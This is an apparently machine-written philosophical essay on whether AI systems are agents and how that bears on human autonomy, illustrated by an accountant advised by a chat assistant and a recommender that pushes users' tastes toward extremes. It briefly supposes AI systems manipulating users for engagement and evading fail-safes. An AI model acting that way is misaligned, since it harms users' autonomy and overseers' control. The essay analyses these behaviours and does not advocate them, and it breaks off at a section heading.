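# Individual and distributed models of AI agency, and what each implies for human autonomy

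## Agents, human autonomy and subjectivity: the terms of the debate

Researchers tend to describe an AI system in one of two ways. In the individual model, it is an agent, a bounded system that originates its own actions and adjusts them in pursuit of a goal, roughly as an animal or a person does. In the distributed model, it is one part of a larger process that runs through people, software, companies and institutions, and any agency arises from the relations among those parts. The choice of model affects where people look for threats to human autonomy, meaning a person's capacity to govern their life by their own reasons and values.

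Suppose an accountant has been unhappy at her firm for about a year. One evening she tells an AI chat assistant about a quarrel with her manager and asks whether she is overreacting. She returns most evenings for the next six weeks and tells it about her savings, her husband's doubts and her old idea of retraining as a teacher. The assistant responds with budgets, questions and encouragement, and finally drafts a letter of resignation. She changes two sentences and hands in the letter.

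On the individual model, the accountant took advice from the assistant, and the two are separate parties divided by the screen. The assistant took in what she wrote and produced replies that served some goal, perhaps to help her or to keep her talking, and she weighed those replies as she might have weighed a friend's. If something went wrong with her decision, one would examine what the assistant did, including whether its advice was sound and honest.

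On the distributed model, the influence instead runs in a loop. Her message about the quarrel shaped the first reply. That reply supplied a phrase for her mood ("burnt out", say), which she used in her next message, and this influenced the reply to that. The replies also reflected how a company had trained the software, first on a very large body of text that included many strangers' accounts of leaving their jobs, and then towards the sort of answer that people rate highly. Her own conversations may be used in the next round of training, depending on the company's policy. It is hard to say where in this loop the advice began, or who gave it.

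Both descriptions fit the same events. The dispute is about whether the assistant was a second party to her decision or part of the process by which she reached it, and what would make the decision hers in either case.

Such an assistant runs on a language model, a program that takes a text, computes which token (a fragment of a word) is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. A general learning procedure sets the model's internal numerical values from the training text, without its makers writing rules for what it should say. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, call most current AI systems essentially token-prediction machines, though ones that show some ability to generalise to new uses.

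A software agent is a program, now usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as searching the web, running code or sending e-mail, then checking the result and choosing the next step. Chai and Railton note that, for now, the goals come mostly from people, while the system works out sub-goals and plans. If the accountant had told the software to find three teacher-training courses and apply to them, it would have worked as a software agent. Whether it would then be an agent in the philosophical sense depends on conditions that philosophers dispute.

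### Machine autonomy and human autonomy

Engineers also speak of autonomy, but in a much thinner sense than philosophers do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines an AI agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers mean it to run without a user's involvement. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) similarly defines the autonomy of hospital software as the ability to function with little or no human intervention after deployment. Autonomy in this sense comes in degrees and has little to do with how much a system can do, which *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* calls agency. A program that can call only a calculator has low agency, whereas one with many tools that stops to ask its user for approval has more agency and less autonomy.

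Tampere University's *What does it mean for AI systems to respect human autonomy?* uses the term "functional autonomy" for operating without outside control, as bees, buffaloes and robot vacuum cleaners do. Human autonomy also requires control over one's impulses and the ability to assess reasons and pursue what one considers valuable, which a robot vacuum cleaner lacks however long it runs unattended.

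Machine autonomy and human autonomy can therefore vary separately, although people sometimes talk as if humans could transfer their autonomy to machines. The accountant's assistant has almost no machine autonomy, since it does nothing until she types, yet she used it at every stage of her decision. Conversely, she could let an unattended program move her pension between funds without losing any of her own autonomy, provided she understood and wanted the arrangement. A scale of machine autonomy is useful for deciding how closely to supervise a system, but it is a poor guide to whether the system's users still run their own lives.

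### When is a desire one's own?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) defines autonomy as being directed by desires and considerations that belong to one's authentic self and do not simply come from outside. Philosophers usually divide the requirements into competency (rational thought, self-control, freedom from serious self-deception) and authenticity (the desires have to be one's own). Most adults meet a basic standard of both, but a person can still fall short in one area of life, like a smoker who manages everything else well but cannot quit. The accountant is plainly a competent adult, so the doubt concerns only her wish to leave.

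Everyone's desires have outside causes, and an account of autonomy has to identify which of those causes undermine it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes this as the question all such accounts try to answer. It reports agreement on the standard examples, brainwashing and addiction, but not on what exactly is wrong in them.

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave an influential answer in 1971. People have desires, and they also have desires about their desires. A second-order volition, in Frankfurt's terms, is wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* illustrates this with his three drug addicts. One takes the drug but wishes that his craving did not move him to act. Another takes it and is glad to have the craving; if it faded, he would try to get it back. The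 third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no view about which of his desires should move him. Frankfurt offered this as a theory of free will, and later writers adopted it as a model of autonomy. On this model, if the accountant wholeheartedly endorses her wish to leave, the wish is hers, wherever it came from.

Gerald Dworkin, who developed a similar account, later dropped the requirement that people identify with their desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, he kept the requirement that they be able to ask whether they do. This is easier to satisfy, and people who do not approve of everything about themselves can still meet it. The accountant would meet it if at some point she could have wondered whether she really wanted this.

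Whatever shaped a desire may also have shaped the person's endorsement of it. The standard example is Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* discusses at length. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his career and counts her own friendships as unimportant. She appears to be entirely content with this, so on Frankfurt's account she is autonomous, which many feminist philosophers find hard to accept. Requiring her to endorse her endorsement only raises the same doubt again, and so on without end. In the accountant's case, the same six weeks of replies may have strengthened her wish to leave and persuaded her that the wish came from her better self.

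John Christman judges a desire by how the person came to have it and whether she would reject it if she knew its history. In *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, Prunkl (2023) summarizes the test: a desire is authentic if and only if the person would not feel alienated from it on critical reflection. That reflection must be free of distorting influences, or the Deferential Wife would pass this test too. Suppose the accountant reads through all six weeks of the conversation with a clear head, and learns how often the replies agreed with her and what the company gains when she keeps typing. She may think that she needed somebody to say it aloud, in which case the decision was hers, or she may feel that she was manipulated.

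Prunkl concludes that to find out whether an AI system manipulates people, researchers must check whether users endorse their decisions on reflection, as well as observe what they do. This is sensible, but there is evidence that such endorsements can mislead. Cavalli's *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI* describes a Lund University experiment in which participants chose the face they found more attractive, and the experimenters then handed them one they had not chosen. Most did not notice and went on to explain their reasons for the choice. Liking a face is a quick and trivial judgement, unlike resigning, so the result does not refute Christman's test. It does mean that a fluent explanation given afterwards is weak evidence that the stated reasons led to the decision.

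Frankfurt and Christman both start from a person who looks inward. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, whose work at the turn of the century did much to popularize the phrase "relational autonomy", start from the fact that people are socially and historically embedded. On the causal version of this view, relationships build the capacity for autonomy but can also stunt it. Jennifer Nedelsky writes that what enables people to be autonomous is "not isolation, but relationships", with parents, teachers, friends and loved ones. On the constitutive version, certain social conditions are part of what autonomy is, so a slave lacks autonomy whatever his state of mind.

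The causal version raises different questions about the accountant. Did the conversations leave her better able to trust her own judgement, or did she end up checking every thought with the assistant first? Did she stop talking to her husband about the decision? The answers could be bad even if the decision was good and she never regrets it.

The constitutive version is harder to apply and carries a risk. If autonomy requires decent social conditions, people who live in bad ones lack it, and others may take that as permission to decide for them. Uma Narayan objects to treating women who live in seclusion in a Sufi community in India as dupes when they can state both the drawbacks and the benefits of the practice. The same caution applies to claims that heavy users of AI assistants no longer know their own minds.

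Cavalli, a doctoral researcher in Paris whose essay appeared in the magazine *Noema* in May 2026, goes further in the relational direction. He draws on the philosopher and psychoanalyst Cornelius Castoriadis, who said in a 1990 interview that "autonomy is an ongoing process" and called the idea of an autonomous person outside every external influence "a philosophical fantasy". Cavalli turns this into a scale from 0, complete determination, to 1, self-determination, along which a person moves as their circumstances change. He therefore argues that people who want to protect autonomy should attend first to the surroundings in which preferences form, and that AI systems are a growing part of those surroundings.

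The neuroethicist Eric Racine has observed that the abstractness of the traditional ideal protects it from inconvenient facts, and critics may worry that Cavalli's version loses this protection. If autonomy rises and falls with the environment, a court or a doctor might conclude that a patient's consent counts for less on a bad day. Cavalli replies that informed consent and legal responsibility are achievements to defend, and that he wants to change only their basis. A larger gap is that he gives no method for measuring autonomy on his scale. The scale allows for the six weeks to have raised or lowered the accountant's autonomy, but deciding which requires a criterion for bad influence, and the older accounts are still the best source of one. A process view combined with Christman's test looks more usable than either alone.

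### Prunkl's two distinctions

Carina Prunkl's own contribution is to sort these ideas into a form that policymakers can use. Guidelines on AI nearly all promise to protect human autonomy, but some mean protection from deception and manipulation and others mean that people should keep control over decisions. Prunkl traces the difference to two dimensions of autonomy. Authenticity concerns whether a person's beliefs, values and motives are their own. Agency, in her usage, concerns whether the person can act on them, which requires meaningful options. (This is agency as a feature of a human life, and it should not be confused with the question of whether a piece of software is an agent.)

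An AI system can harm a person's authenticity without harming their agency, or the reverse. Manipulation damages authenticity, and so does what philosophers call adaptive preference formation, in which people come to want only what is on offer. Agency suffers when a biased algorithm denies someone health care, when surveillance narrows what people dare to do, or when people hand over so many decisions that they lose the skill of making them. The accountant might want to teach, by any test of authenticity, and have her application rejected by an automated screening program, which a rule against manipulation would not prevent. Or she might be free to become a teacher but have acquired that wish from an AI system's slanted replies, in which case a guaranteed right of appeal to a human would not help her.

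Elsewhere she distinguishes AI systems that people use as tools from those that take on agential roles. In a Facebook experiment published in 2014, researchers showed some users mostly cheerful posts from friends and others mostly gloomy ones, and the users' own posts shifted, on average, in the same direction. The software was a tool in this experiment because it carried out, at scale, a method and purpose that the researchers had fixed.

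In her hypothetical example of an agential role, two self-driving cars are on a narrow lane where neither can overtake. Adam, in front, is nervous and keeps braking, which delays Beatrix behind him. He does not brake when Beatrix's car is very close, because he fears a collision. Her car learns by trial and error to arrive as fast as is safely possible, so it could learn to tailgate Adam without anyone instructing it to intimidate him.

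The accountant's assistant could fit either description. If the company had instructed it to steer unhappy workers towards a recruitment site that the company owned, it would be the company's tool. If the company had trained it only to keep people talking, and it had found on its own that certain replies kept her unhappy enough to return each evening, it would have taken on an agential role. Prunkl accepts that most real systems show something of both, and she values the distinction for the remedies it suggests. Tools call for limits on use, and systems that find their own means also call for technical work on their design. But both descriptions still treat the AI system as separate from the user, whether it acts on her or somebody uses it on her. The distinction has no obvious place for the circuit that ran through the accountant's own messages, or for the claim that such a system can become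 part of a person's own mind.

### Subjectivity and subjectivation

Autonomy concerns how people govern themselves. Subjectivity is more basic and concerns a person's standing and experience as a self who thinks, judges and acts. Others can deny a person that standing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on the Self* (1999) discusses Simone de Beauvoir's claim that man is the Subject and woman the Other, where being the Other means counting as a mere thing. A system that sorts job applicants by score might treat an applicant in much this way without changing any of her desires.

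People also have to become subjects, through a social process called subjectivation. The term is most closely associated with the French philosopher and historian Michel Foucault, who noted that "subject" can mean both a person under somebody's control and a person attached to an identity through self-knowledge. In his view, schools, clinics, prisons and confessionals formed people as well as restraining them, by teaching them to understand and examine themselves as patients, delinquents or sinners.

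Fourneret and Yvert (2019), in *Digital Normativity*, use a nearly identical word, subjectivization, with less emphasis on power. They mean the gradual process by which schooling, work and other experience form a person who is aware of being free and responsible. Algorithms are now part of that experience. A search engine can widen a person's knowledge and sharpen their judgement, but it can also rank what they find by statistical patterns that take no account of the person as a subject.

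Fourneret and Yvert grant that algorithms have only an "autonomy of execution", because they follow rules that people set. They worry, however, that people will get into the habit of deferring to them. A judge who departs from a program's estimate of the risk that a prisoner will reoffend bears a heavier burden if things go badly, so judges may stop departing from it, and in practice the program then decides. They also cite a warning from Étienne de La Boétie, the sixteenth-century French writer on tyranny, that people born into servitude serve without regret. These arguments concern what could happen and are not based on measurements, and people have raised similar fears about earlier technologies. Still, they raise a difficulty for accounts of autonomy that rely on reflection.

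Over six weeks, the accountant learned to describe herself as burnt out and undervalued, with transferable skills. She is old enough to remember how she described herself before, so she can compare the two descriptions when she rereads the conversation. Christman's test depends on a person being able to make that comparison. Someone who has discussed every quarrel and ambition with an AI assistant since childhood may endorse the resulting view of themselves on full reflection, but their standards for judging it will have come partly from the same conversations.

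## Modelling an AI system as a single agent

In the individual model, the accountant's AI assistant is a second party to her decision. A friend who gave her the same advice would be a second party because a friend is an agent, so the model works only if the assistant is also an agent, or enough like one for the comparison to hold.

Lassiter and Bent (2026) report in *Defining AI Agents* that "AI agent" still has no widely accepted definition, about fifty years after computer scientists began to use the term. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition requires a language model that directs its own process and tool use. A fixed script that renews a subscription every month could satisfy OpenAI's wording but not Anthropic's.

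Philosophers of action have written a lot about agency, but most of them do not address the first question about an AI system, which is whether it can act at all. Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency*, points out that they usually ask whether a piece of behaviour is an action or merely something that happens to a person, as when a magnetic pulse to the brain makes someone's hand rise. They can start there because they mostly study healthy adults, whose agency nobody doubts.

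### Four conditions

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) takes its conditions for agency from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009). A system has agency if it has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms that regulate its dealings with those surroundings, and adjusts its behaviour in light of those goals or norms. A system that lacks any one of these has no agency, so on this account agency is binary.

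A thermostat seems to meet all four conditions. Its casing separates it from the room, its own switch turns the heater on and off, its goal is a temperature of 20 degrees, and it responds to the temperature it measures. A wall that falls when a wrecking ball strikes it does not qualify, because the movement started with the ball and its operator. Most people would still hesitate to call a thermostat an agent, which suggests that the conditions are too loose.

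The accountant's assistant is harder to model as a single agent. One could draw its boundary around the program, her one conversation with it, or the character she came to know over six weeks. It did nothing until she typed, but its own computations produced the words of each reply. Its replies changed as she told it more. Its goal could have been to help her, to earn high ratings or to continue the text, and all three fit most of what it wrote.

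The 2009 account, as Figà-Talamanca summarizes it in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, requires a system's goal or norm to come from within the system itself, whereas Abel and colleagues require only that the system have one. This difference determines whether most AI systems count as agents, because people still set most of those systems' goals, as Chai and Railton observed. The stricter condition excludes the thermostat, and also the assistant, whose goals came from the company's training. But it is hard to apply consistently, because people get their hunger from evolution and many of their other goals from their parents, and we still consider them agents. Excluding the assistant therefore requires explaining why training is a worse origin for a goal than upbringing.

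### Dennett, Floridi and Sanders, and Dung

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system has goals when attributing them to it helps people predict and explain what it does, and that having a goal involves little more than this. People can predict a thing's behaviour from its physics, or from its design if they assume it works as its makers intended. They can also treat it as having beliefs and desires and work out what it would then do, which Dennett called taking the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess program, for example, usually predicts its moves better by assuming that it wants to take their queen than by tracing the currents in the chip. A pocket calculator has no goals on this view, because saying that it wants to get the sum right does not make its behaviour any clearer.

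The accountant took the intentional stance without thinking about it. She treated the assistant as a sympathetic acquaintance who wanted to encourage her, and for six weeks this predicted its replies quite well. In *Social Agency for Artifacts*, Symons and Abumusab (2024) doubt that such everyday judgements are reliable enough for AI systems. Companies have commercial reasons to build products that exploit the habits by which people recognize agents, so a chatbot can invite the stance even if it has little real agency. Dennett's criterion is stricter than a first impression, because the predictions have to keep succeeding. If the assistant lost everything she had told it whenever she opened a new conversation, her picture of a loyal acquaintance would fail, but she would not find out unless she opened one.

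In 2004, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed criteria for agency that make no reference to minds. They wanted to hold artificial systems to account without first settling whether those systems have feelings, intentions or free will. On their criteria, an agent is interactive (it responds to its surroundings and acts on them), autonomous (it can change its state without a stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which it changes state, for instance by learning). Figà-Talamanca illustrates this with a self-driving car that learns of an obstacle on its planned route and takes another route without telling the driver.

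Floridi and Sanders add that the verdict depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features an observer chooses to record. Someone who reads only the accountant's conversation sees something that learned about her marriage and her savings. An engineer who also inspects the model's parameters would see that they stayed the same for all six weeks while the text that went into the model grew longer. The assistant is adaptable at the reader's level of abstraction and arguably not at the engineer's.

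In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung describes each system by a profile with five dimensions instead of giving a single verdict. The basic dimension is goal-directedness, which a system has if it aims for certain states in many different situations and restores them after a disturbance. Autonomy is the ability to start one's own behaviour and to learn instead of relying on what a designer built in, which is close to what engineers mean by machine autonomy. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without another party's help. Planning covers how far ahead a system can act, including whether it takes steps that are useful only for what they make possible later. Intentionality is the most demanding dimension and requires acting for reasons that one can reflect on and then accept or reject. Dung argues that the other four dimensions presuppose some goal-directedness. For example, a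 robot that moved entirely at random could start moving by itself and knock things over, but its movements would serve no purpose.

A profile allows comparisons that a yes-or-no account cannot express. The accountant's assistant has almost no autonomy and almost no efficacy, since the accountant hands in the letter herself. If she let it search for training courses at night and send off applications, it would score higher on both dimensions with no change to the underlying language model. A program that plays a video game scores higher than the chat assistant on autonomy but affects only a virtual world. One system is clearly more agentic than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some. If each system scores higher on a different dimension, the comparison has to specify which dimension it concerns.

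Chai and Railton also suggest thinking of agency in several dimensions. Symons and Abumusab want ethicists to abandon thresholds, arguing that a sharp line between agents and non-agents distracts from the particular ways in which AI systems affect friendships, workplaces and other social relations. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, defend a threshold, though not one that only adult humans can reach. Once people regard something as an agent, they treat it differently. For example, the owner of a cat that pushes things off tables learns to put the mugs away. People rely on machines but trust other people, so they might leave an AI system unsupervised if they took it for an agent like themselves. If it only has some agent-like qualities, they should keep fail-safes in place.

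Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil put the threshold at systems whose actions and goals always depend on their accessible history, their abilities and their environment. They judged that the language models of the time fell short, but suggested that an architecture combining such a model with modules for carrying out tasks might eventually reach it. Their practical argument is weaker than it looks. Unlike a passive system, one that pursues goals may find ways around a fail-safe, so crossing the threshold would often be a reason for more safeguards. It is therefore worth finding out what a system would do in changed circumstances, which neither a profile nor a threshold shows directly.

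### A causal test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a definition of an agent that can be tested by experiment. An agent is, roughly, a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently, where a policy is the rule by which a system picks an action from what it observes. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water well, but it is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximize profit does meet the definition, since it would set them differently if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

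The main example in "Discovering Agents" is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares in a row, with cheese at one end. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite one. If it heads right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, against 0.30 if it heads left, so it heads right. If an experimenter changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, and gives the mouse enough trials to discover this, the chances of success swap and the mouse starts to head left.

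The same kind of experiment can identify the mouse's goal. The mouse will respond to changes in the ice, because slipping affects whether it reaches the cheese. But if the experimenters decided whether it got the cheese regardless of where it stood, changes in the ice would make no difference to its choices. Its position is therefore a means and the cheese is the goal. Kenton and colleagues also check that the mouse stops responding once its choice has no effect on anything, which rules out behaviour that varies with the world for reasons unrelated to the behaviour's consequences.

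The mouse must be able to learn about each change. If the experimenter moved the cheese once without warning, the mouse would head the usual way, and we could not tell from the trial whether it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues prove that their method identifies agents correctly under several assumptions, including that every agent makes the best possible response in every situation. Real animals and programs often respond badly, so a system that fails to adapt may or may not be an agent.

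Under Kenton and colleagues' test, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would not adapt if its actions had different effects. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would keep switching it on in the cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does adapt. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems that learn by trial and error. After training, the program usually applies a fixed policy and fails the test, while the training process passes. They take this to show that simple agents often get their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

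Language models fit this pattern less neatly, because people can tell them about a change, as they would tell a person. A software agent that is told a website has closed may look for another, even though its internal values have not changed since training. How reliably it would respond to less obvious changes has to be tested case by case.

The test covers only part of what the four conditions require. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, a post that shares three authors with the paper, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues interpret agency as goal-directedness, or acting as if one were trying to push the world in a particular direction. Experimenters have to decide where the system ends before they start the experiment.

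### A planner and a ranker

A small invented example shows what the test can detect. Suppose that a video service shows a user one item a week. The user's taste, x, lies between 0 and 1, where 0 might stand for mild political commentary and 1 for the most extreme kind. Each week taste moves a fifth of the way towards the item shown. The user's engagement that week, meaning the attention that the service earns, is

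1 − (item − x)² + x.

The squared term lowers engagement as the item gets further from the user's current taste, and the final x makes users with stronger tastes watch more overall.

One version of the service uses a planner, a program that knows these rules and picks items to maximize total engagement over this week and the next. Let d be the distance by which this week's item goes beyond taste. Engagement this week is 1 − d² + x, and taste then rises to x + d/5. Next week is the last one that the planner takes into account, so its best plan for that week is an item exactly at the new taste, which earns 1 + x + d/5. The total is

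2 + 2x + d/5 − d².

The net gain from showing an item d beyond the user's taste, d/5 − d², is largest where its slope, 1/5 − 2d, is zero, so d = 0.1. The planner gives up 0.01 of engagement now to gain 0.02 a week later. Each week it plans two weeks ahead again and shows an item 0.1 beyond the user's current taste. Taste rises by a fifth of 0.1, or 0.02, each week, so a user who started at 0.3 is at 0.5 after ten weeks. A planner that looked three weeks ahead would gain from the higher taste twice, and would start with an item 0.2 beyond taste.

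Another version uses a ranker that has no model of how taste changes and no long-term objective. It learned from past clicks that users click on items 0.1 beyond their taste, and it shows them such items. Its user's taste also moves from 0.3 to 0.5 in ten weeks. Someone who watched only the items and the user could not tell the two programs apart.

Suppose items stop affecting taste, perhaps because users have become set in their views, and the planner receives the new rule. The total becomes 2 + 2x − d², which is largest at d = 0, so the planner goes back to showing items that exactly match users' taste, while the ranker's policy stays the same. Only the planner changes its policy in response to the new effects of its actions, so only the planner passes the causal test.

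| Situation | Planner's item | Ranker's item | Taste after ten weeks, from 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items move taste; planner looks two weeks ahead | 0.1 beyond taste | 0.1 beyond taste | 0.5 with either |
| Items no longer move taste | At taste | 0.1 beyond taste | 0.3 with either |
| Items move taste; objective covers one week | At taste | 0.1 beyond taste | 0.3 with the planner, 0.5 with the ranker |

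The last row matters most for stopping the drift. If the company limits the planner's objective to a single week, the planner gains nothing from a stronger taste next week, so it shows items that match users' current taste. The limit doesn't affect the ranker, which never had such an objective. To stop the ranker's drift, the company would have to change the records it learns from or forbid items beyond users' current taste. Someone taking the intentional stance would have described both programs as trying to make users more extreme. That description would have predicted both perfectly for ten weeks, but it would have led the company to a remedy that works only for the planner.

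Wong distinguishes two ways of studying agency. Researchers taking the behavioural approach watch a system and ask whether its conduct makes sense only if it is an agent. Those taking the architectural approach look for the internal organization that acting requires. Ten weeks of watching cannot distinguish the planner from the ranker, but researchers can tell them apart by reading their code or by running an experiment that changes the effects of the items. Dung draws a related line between goal-directed control, in which a system works out the value of possible outcomes and which actions lead to them, and habitual control, in which it learns the value of the actions themselves. The planner fits the first description, and the ranker is closer to the second. Researchers who study animals distinguish the two kinds of control by making a reward worthless and watching whether the animal keeps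 working for it.

The example gives a clear result because it stipulates what each program knows. A planner with a fixed, outdated model of taste would keep showing items 0.1 beyond the user's taste, and would fail the test even though it plans. The ranker's result also depends on how long we observe it and how much of the surrounding process we include. Suppose the company retrains it every month on new clicks. If users click slightly beyond their taste because they like some novelty, the retrained ranker behaves as before even after items have stopped affecting taste. Suppose instead that the training records came from another part of the service, where the planner chose the items and users clicked on whatever it offered. Once the planner went back to showing items that matched users' taste, users would click on those, and the next ranker would learn to show them. The deployed ranker would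 still fail the test, but the whole process of choosing, recording and retraining would pass it.

Kenton and colleagues found a similar complication in a 2021 proposal by Tom Everitt and others, in which a recommender pursues the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions instead of the user's actual clicks. The proposal's diagram of the system implied that the recommender would have no incentive to change anyone's opinions. Kenton and colleagues, who include Everitt, noticed that the diagram left out how engineers obtain the model. If they fit it to past clicks, as is common, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the predictions and therefore the recommendations. On this reading, the system does influence users in a goal-directed way, even though its designers meant to remove the incentive. The proposal may still be safe if the predictions come from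 some other procedure, but the original diagram does not show which procedure is used.

### Relative or arbitrary?

Whether the ranker is an agent depended on whether the analyst included its retraining. Abel and colleagues argue that judgements about agency depend on the analyst's choices for every system and for each of the four conditions. They say a judgement requires a reference frame, which is a set of prior commitments about what counts as the boundary, the source of action, the goal and the adaptation.

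The boundary between an agent and its surroundings can be drawn in different places. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person's stick may belong with the person or with the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. Similarly, if a program learns through a neural network, an engineer could draw the boundary around the whole network and its random number generator, or around only the last few layers. The computer scientist Nan Jiang showed that this choice can change important quantities, including which policy is best.

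Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables the analyst puts in the model. The choice of goal is even less constrained. A broken thermostat that always sets 20 degrees fits the goal of setting 20 degrees, and a rock fits the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. The same problem arises formally when inferring rewards from behaviour, because a reward function that assigns zero to everything is consistent with whatever a system does. Behaviour alone therefore cannot identify a goal, and the analyst has to add a principle, such as a preference for simple goals or, following Dennett, for goals that are useful in explanation.

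Adaptation raises the same difficulty. The engineer Lotfi Zadeh argued in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. A program that maps each input to a fixed output is adaptive if we count changes in its output, but not if we count only changes in the rule it follows.

Abel and colleagues call these commitments arbitrary, but their argument shows only that agency is relative to them, not that any choice is as good as any other. It therefore does not leave whether an agent advised the accountant up to whoever tells the story. Speed is relative in much the same way. A passenger walking down the aisle of a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, and neither is the real speed, but everyone who measures from the carriage will get the same figure. Likewise, if the boundary is drawn around each deployed program and the variables are items,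 taste and engagement, the planner passes the causal test and the ranker fails it, whoever runs the test.

Some frames are also mistaken. Kenton and colleagues discuss a common machine learning design in which a critic estimates the reward each possible action would bring and an actor follows the critic's advice. A detailed diagram of this design accurately shows two agents, an actor that seeks the critic's approval and a critic that seeks accurate estimates. A coarser diagram, also accurate, shows a single agent that seeks reward. A third diagram looks reasonable at first but treats the critic as the only agent and the actor as mere mechanism. It wrongly implies that the system is not trying to influence its surroundings or its reward, which would mislead an analyst judging the design's safety.

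The comparison with speed is imperfect, because physicists have exact rules for converting a measurement from one frame into another, while Abel and colleagues neither formally define a reference frame nor settle how to choose one. They mention Dennett's criterion of usefulness as a candidate, but what is useful depends on a person's purpose. A company that draws the boundary around its deployed ranker can truthfully state that the program pursues no goal and would not respond if its effects on users changed. A regulator who includes the retraining might reach the opposite conclusion without getting any facts wrong. The regulator's frame is better for protecting users, because the regulator wants to explain the drift in their taste, and retraining is part of the cause.

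Dung accepts Dennett's account of minimal goals, but he holds that they consist in objective patterns of behaviour, which observers can pick out by taking the intentional stance. The planner, for example, would return to taste if items lost their effect, whether or not anyone tested this. But observers have to decide which of these patterns count as agency.

### The octopus's arm

Figà-Talamanca objects that criteria of this kind are too permissive, using the octopus arm as a test case. About three fifths of an octopus's nervous system lies in its arms. Information about an arm's position does not seem to reach the central brain, and a severed arm keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. When an octopus fetches food, the arm has to bend at the right points to reach the mouth, which is hard to compute for a limb without bones. A 2015 study by Richter and colleagues found that the arm's own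 nerves, not the brain, determine where it bends.

Figà-Talamanca argues that the arm is an agent on Floridi and Sanders's criteria. It is interactive because it can tell food from other things by touch and chemical sense, and reacts accordingly. It is autonomous because it can act without coordination from the brain, even when detached. He also counts it as adaptable because it appears to store movement patterns the animal learned through experience. Yet it seems odd to call the arm an agent in its own right.

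Figà-Talamanca argues that an octopus arm's movement counts as fetching food only because of what the whole octopus is doing. If a severed arm made exactly the same movement, with the same nervous activity, there would be no mouth for the food to reach, and observers could equally well call the movement inspection or twitching. He says the arm lacks functional unity, which a system has when it both generates its goals and pursues them. The arm pursues goals that it did not generate, and he denies agency to the octopus's brain on its own as well. He argues that AI systems are in the arm's position. The software in a self-driving car is driving only because a person decided to go somewhere, and without that decision it is computing routes.

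The argument has a weak point in its biology. Floridi and Sanders require adaptability, and Figà-Talamanca grants that the central brain stores what the octopus learns about the objects it touches. He considers it likely, but not established, that the arm itself learns its movement patterns. If the octopus does the learning and the arm merely stores the result, then the arm resembles the ranker, and a defender of the criteria could exclude it. An experiment could test this by changing what an arm's movements achieve and recording whether the arm's own nerves adjust without the brain. Floridi and Sanders could also accept the result, since they tie agency to a level of abstraction, so the arm may be an agent to an observer who records only the arm, even though it is a part to one who records the whole animal.

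Figà-Talamanca anticipates the objection that people's actions, too, often make sense only within a larger practice. A sailor's tasks are part of navigating the whole ship, but nobody denies that the sailor is an agent. Figà-Talamanca replies that one can describe a sailor's conduct as purposeful without knowing how the ship works, whereas a compass's behaviour has a purpose only through its user. This reply works for the compass and the ranker. It is less convincing for the planner, whose choices respond systematically to their consequences, in a way that an observer could discover without knowing who built it or why. The company supplied the goal of engagement, but the planner could pursue it by making users' tastes more extreme without anyone at the company having thought of that.

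He and Kenton and colleagues therefore use the word "agent" to answer different questions. Functional unity concerns whose goals an action ultimately serves, and by that measure the planner, the ranker and the accountant's assistant are all part of someone else's activity. The causal test concerns whether a system will find new means when circumstances change. It distinguishes the planner from the ranker, which need different remedies. A system can be an agent in the causal sense and still lack goals of its own.

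Figà-Talamanca prefers to call AI systems scaffolds, meaning parts of the environment that people build and use to support their own activity, although he grants that AI systems respond to their users and that it can be hard to determine whose action they carry out. On his view, the assistant's drafting of the accountant's letter was part of an action that she began and finished, much as the bending of an octopus's arm is part of its meal. But unlike the octopus's arm, the assistant was trained by a company on goals that its user did not set.

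## Where one AI system ends and another begins

The four conditions for agency, Dennett's intentional stance and the causal test all apply to a system that somebody has already picked out. Picking out an animal is easy, because a cat has one body, one brain and one history. The accountant's assistant has no such clear boundary. She typed into the same window for six weeks, but the company was running the same language model for many other people at once, on computers in several places, and it may have replaced the model with a newer version in the fourth week. Before anyone can say that the assistant had a goal, or that it steered her, they have to decide what "the assistant" refers to.

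### One aspen or 47,000

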